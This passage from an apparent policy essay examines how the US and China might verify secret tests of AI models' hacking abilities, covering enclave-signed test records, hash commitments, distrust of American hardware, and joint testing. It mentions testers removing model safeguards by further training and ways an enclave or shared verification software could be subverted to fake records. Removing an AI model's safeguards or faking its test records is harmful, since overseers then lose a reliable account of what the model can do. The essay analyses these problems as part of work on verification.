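The hash of the model is of little use at first, because nobody in China has a copy of the model to check it against. If the model were open-weight, Chinese officials could download it and compute the hash themselves. With a closed model, they would have to wait until the developer released it and offered its users the kind of evidence that Schnabl and colleagues describe.

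Even then, the hashes might not match, because testers often work with safeguards removed. Removing them by further training changes the model's parameters and therefore its hash. The enclave would need to make that change itself and sign a record of it, as the enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' system does when it compresses a model.

### What else happened to the model?

If all this worked, China would have good evidence that the agency had tested a particular model on tasks it had fixed beforehand, but none about what else the Americans did with the model. The NSA could use a second copy on another computer to attack foreign networks, and the signed record would be the same.

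An enclave can show that it keeps nothing after a test, but it can't show that there are no copies elsewhere. Warheads are easier to verify in this respect, because a warhead in front of an inspector can't also be on a missile. An enclave also can't stop the testers from telling colleagues at Cyber Command which model scored best.

To confirm that the NSA was only testing the model, China would have to watch every computer on which the agency could run it. China would then learn most of what the agency does. For the same reason, Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their "dead zone" for arms control.

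The record is therefore weak evidence of purpose. An offensive programme could run a genuine test, publish a genuine record and then use the model for attacks. In the earlier worked example, the rival put the chance that the programme was offensive at 32.5% after hearing of a secret test. If a defensive programme would publish a signed record 90% of the time and an offensive one 80% of the time, the record would lower that chance only to about 30%. The sample of tasks is better evidence because it shows what the range imitates, but an attacker could practise on another range.

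Signed records might help more with the narrower question of what happens to flaws that a test finds in real software. The enclave could publish a hash of each flaw report and encrypt the report so that only the software's maker could read it. After repairing the flaw, the maker could publish the report, and anyone could check it against the hash. A hash with no matching report after a year could mean the flaw was still unrepaired. No government is known to have tried this. The scheme would let outsiders check part of a yearly declaration, but testers could still run the same model on the same software outside the enclave and probably find many of the same flaws.

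### Whose hardware?

An enclave's signature is convincing only to someone who trusts the company that made the hardware. Amazon, which made the enclaves used in *Attestable Audits*, is American, and so are Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the main alternatives. A Chinese official could suspect that the US government had obtained a signing key and used it to sign a record of a test that never took place. China's internet regulator raised a similar suspicion in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip sold in China. Nvidia denied that there were any.

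Physical access makes this worse. The government under suspicion would have the machine in its own building, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Philippe and colleagues let inspectors take some of the bubble detectors home to check them. Chinese inspectors could likewise pick one machine at random for the test and take the others apart, but a modern chip has billions of transistors and is much harder to examine than a bubble detector.

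The testers could run the same test on American and Chinese hardware, so that each government had a signature it trusted. But a single broken enclave could then leak the model and the tasks, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. An American developer is also very unlikely to load an unreleased model onto a Chinese chip. The two countries' hardware is diverging too. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the advanced Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne. That week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

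Rivals can more easily agree on mathematics. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking warheads that combines hash functions, including the Russian standard, GOST, so that each side can rely on one it trusts. A country that knew a secret weakness in one function would still have to defeat the other. An American tester could commit to its tasks in the same way, using an American and a Chinese function. Zero-knowledge proofs require even less trust, because Chinese officials could check them on their own computers with software they had written. That is a good reason to keep developing them, even though they are slow.

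### Testing together

Rivals could carry out some tests together or compare their methods instead of checking each other's secret tests. Nuclear rivals did this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This helped their governments agree on how to verify a treaty limiting such tests. The United States proposed something similar in 2023, when it offered to let other countries observe subcritical experiments.

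*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers four risks of such cooperation. It could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. Methods for testing models can also help an attacker. Even the simple instruction "think step by step" greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. In a joint exercise, each side might also need privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, which it could use to sabotage them.

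The paper says that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on verification methods or shared safety protocols, though it doesn't advise against trying. It suggests that they choose less sensitive tests, such as those that check whether a model produces false or biased content. Sharing those tests would do little to reassure a rival worried about hacking.

Allies have made more progress. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that does not include China, has run a joint pilot exercise using British and Singaporean testing software. The British software, Inspect, is free to download, so Chinese testers could use it without waiting for an agreement.

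Chinese and Western scientists also meet unofficially. At a meeting in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, they named verification research as something their countries could work on together. Academics can discuss this more freely than officials because they have fewer secrets to protect, but they are unlikely to know what the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security is testing.

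The American government says it wants an official exchange of testing methods. The exchange that Bessent predicted in November would cover advanced models that developers have not yet released, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech he said the new US–China dialogue was partly meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had already said China was ready to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

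Neither government is known to have announced which methods it would exchange. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who thinks this way will not want to share anything that helps China measure or improve its models' hacking skills.

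The two governments could still exchange advice on isolating test networks, protecting logs and deciding how many attempts are needed for a reliable score. They could also each test how well the same open-weight model hacks the same fictional company, and compare results. Neither would learn much about the other's best models or secret tasks. But their analysts would see that an ordinary hacking test can include removing a model's safeguards, and might be less alarmed when they heard of a secret test.

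The governments could also jointly build the software for signed test records. Here, too, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that one partner might hide a flaw in the software and later use it to fake compliance. It recommends publishing the code and paying outsiders who find flaws. The governments could try the software first on unclassified tests, where a hidden flaw would do little harm.
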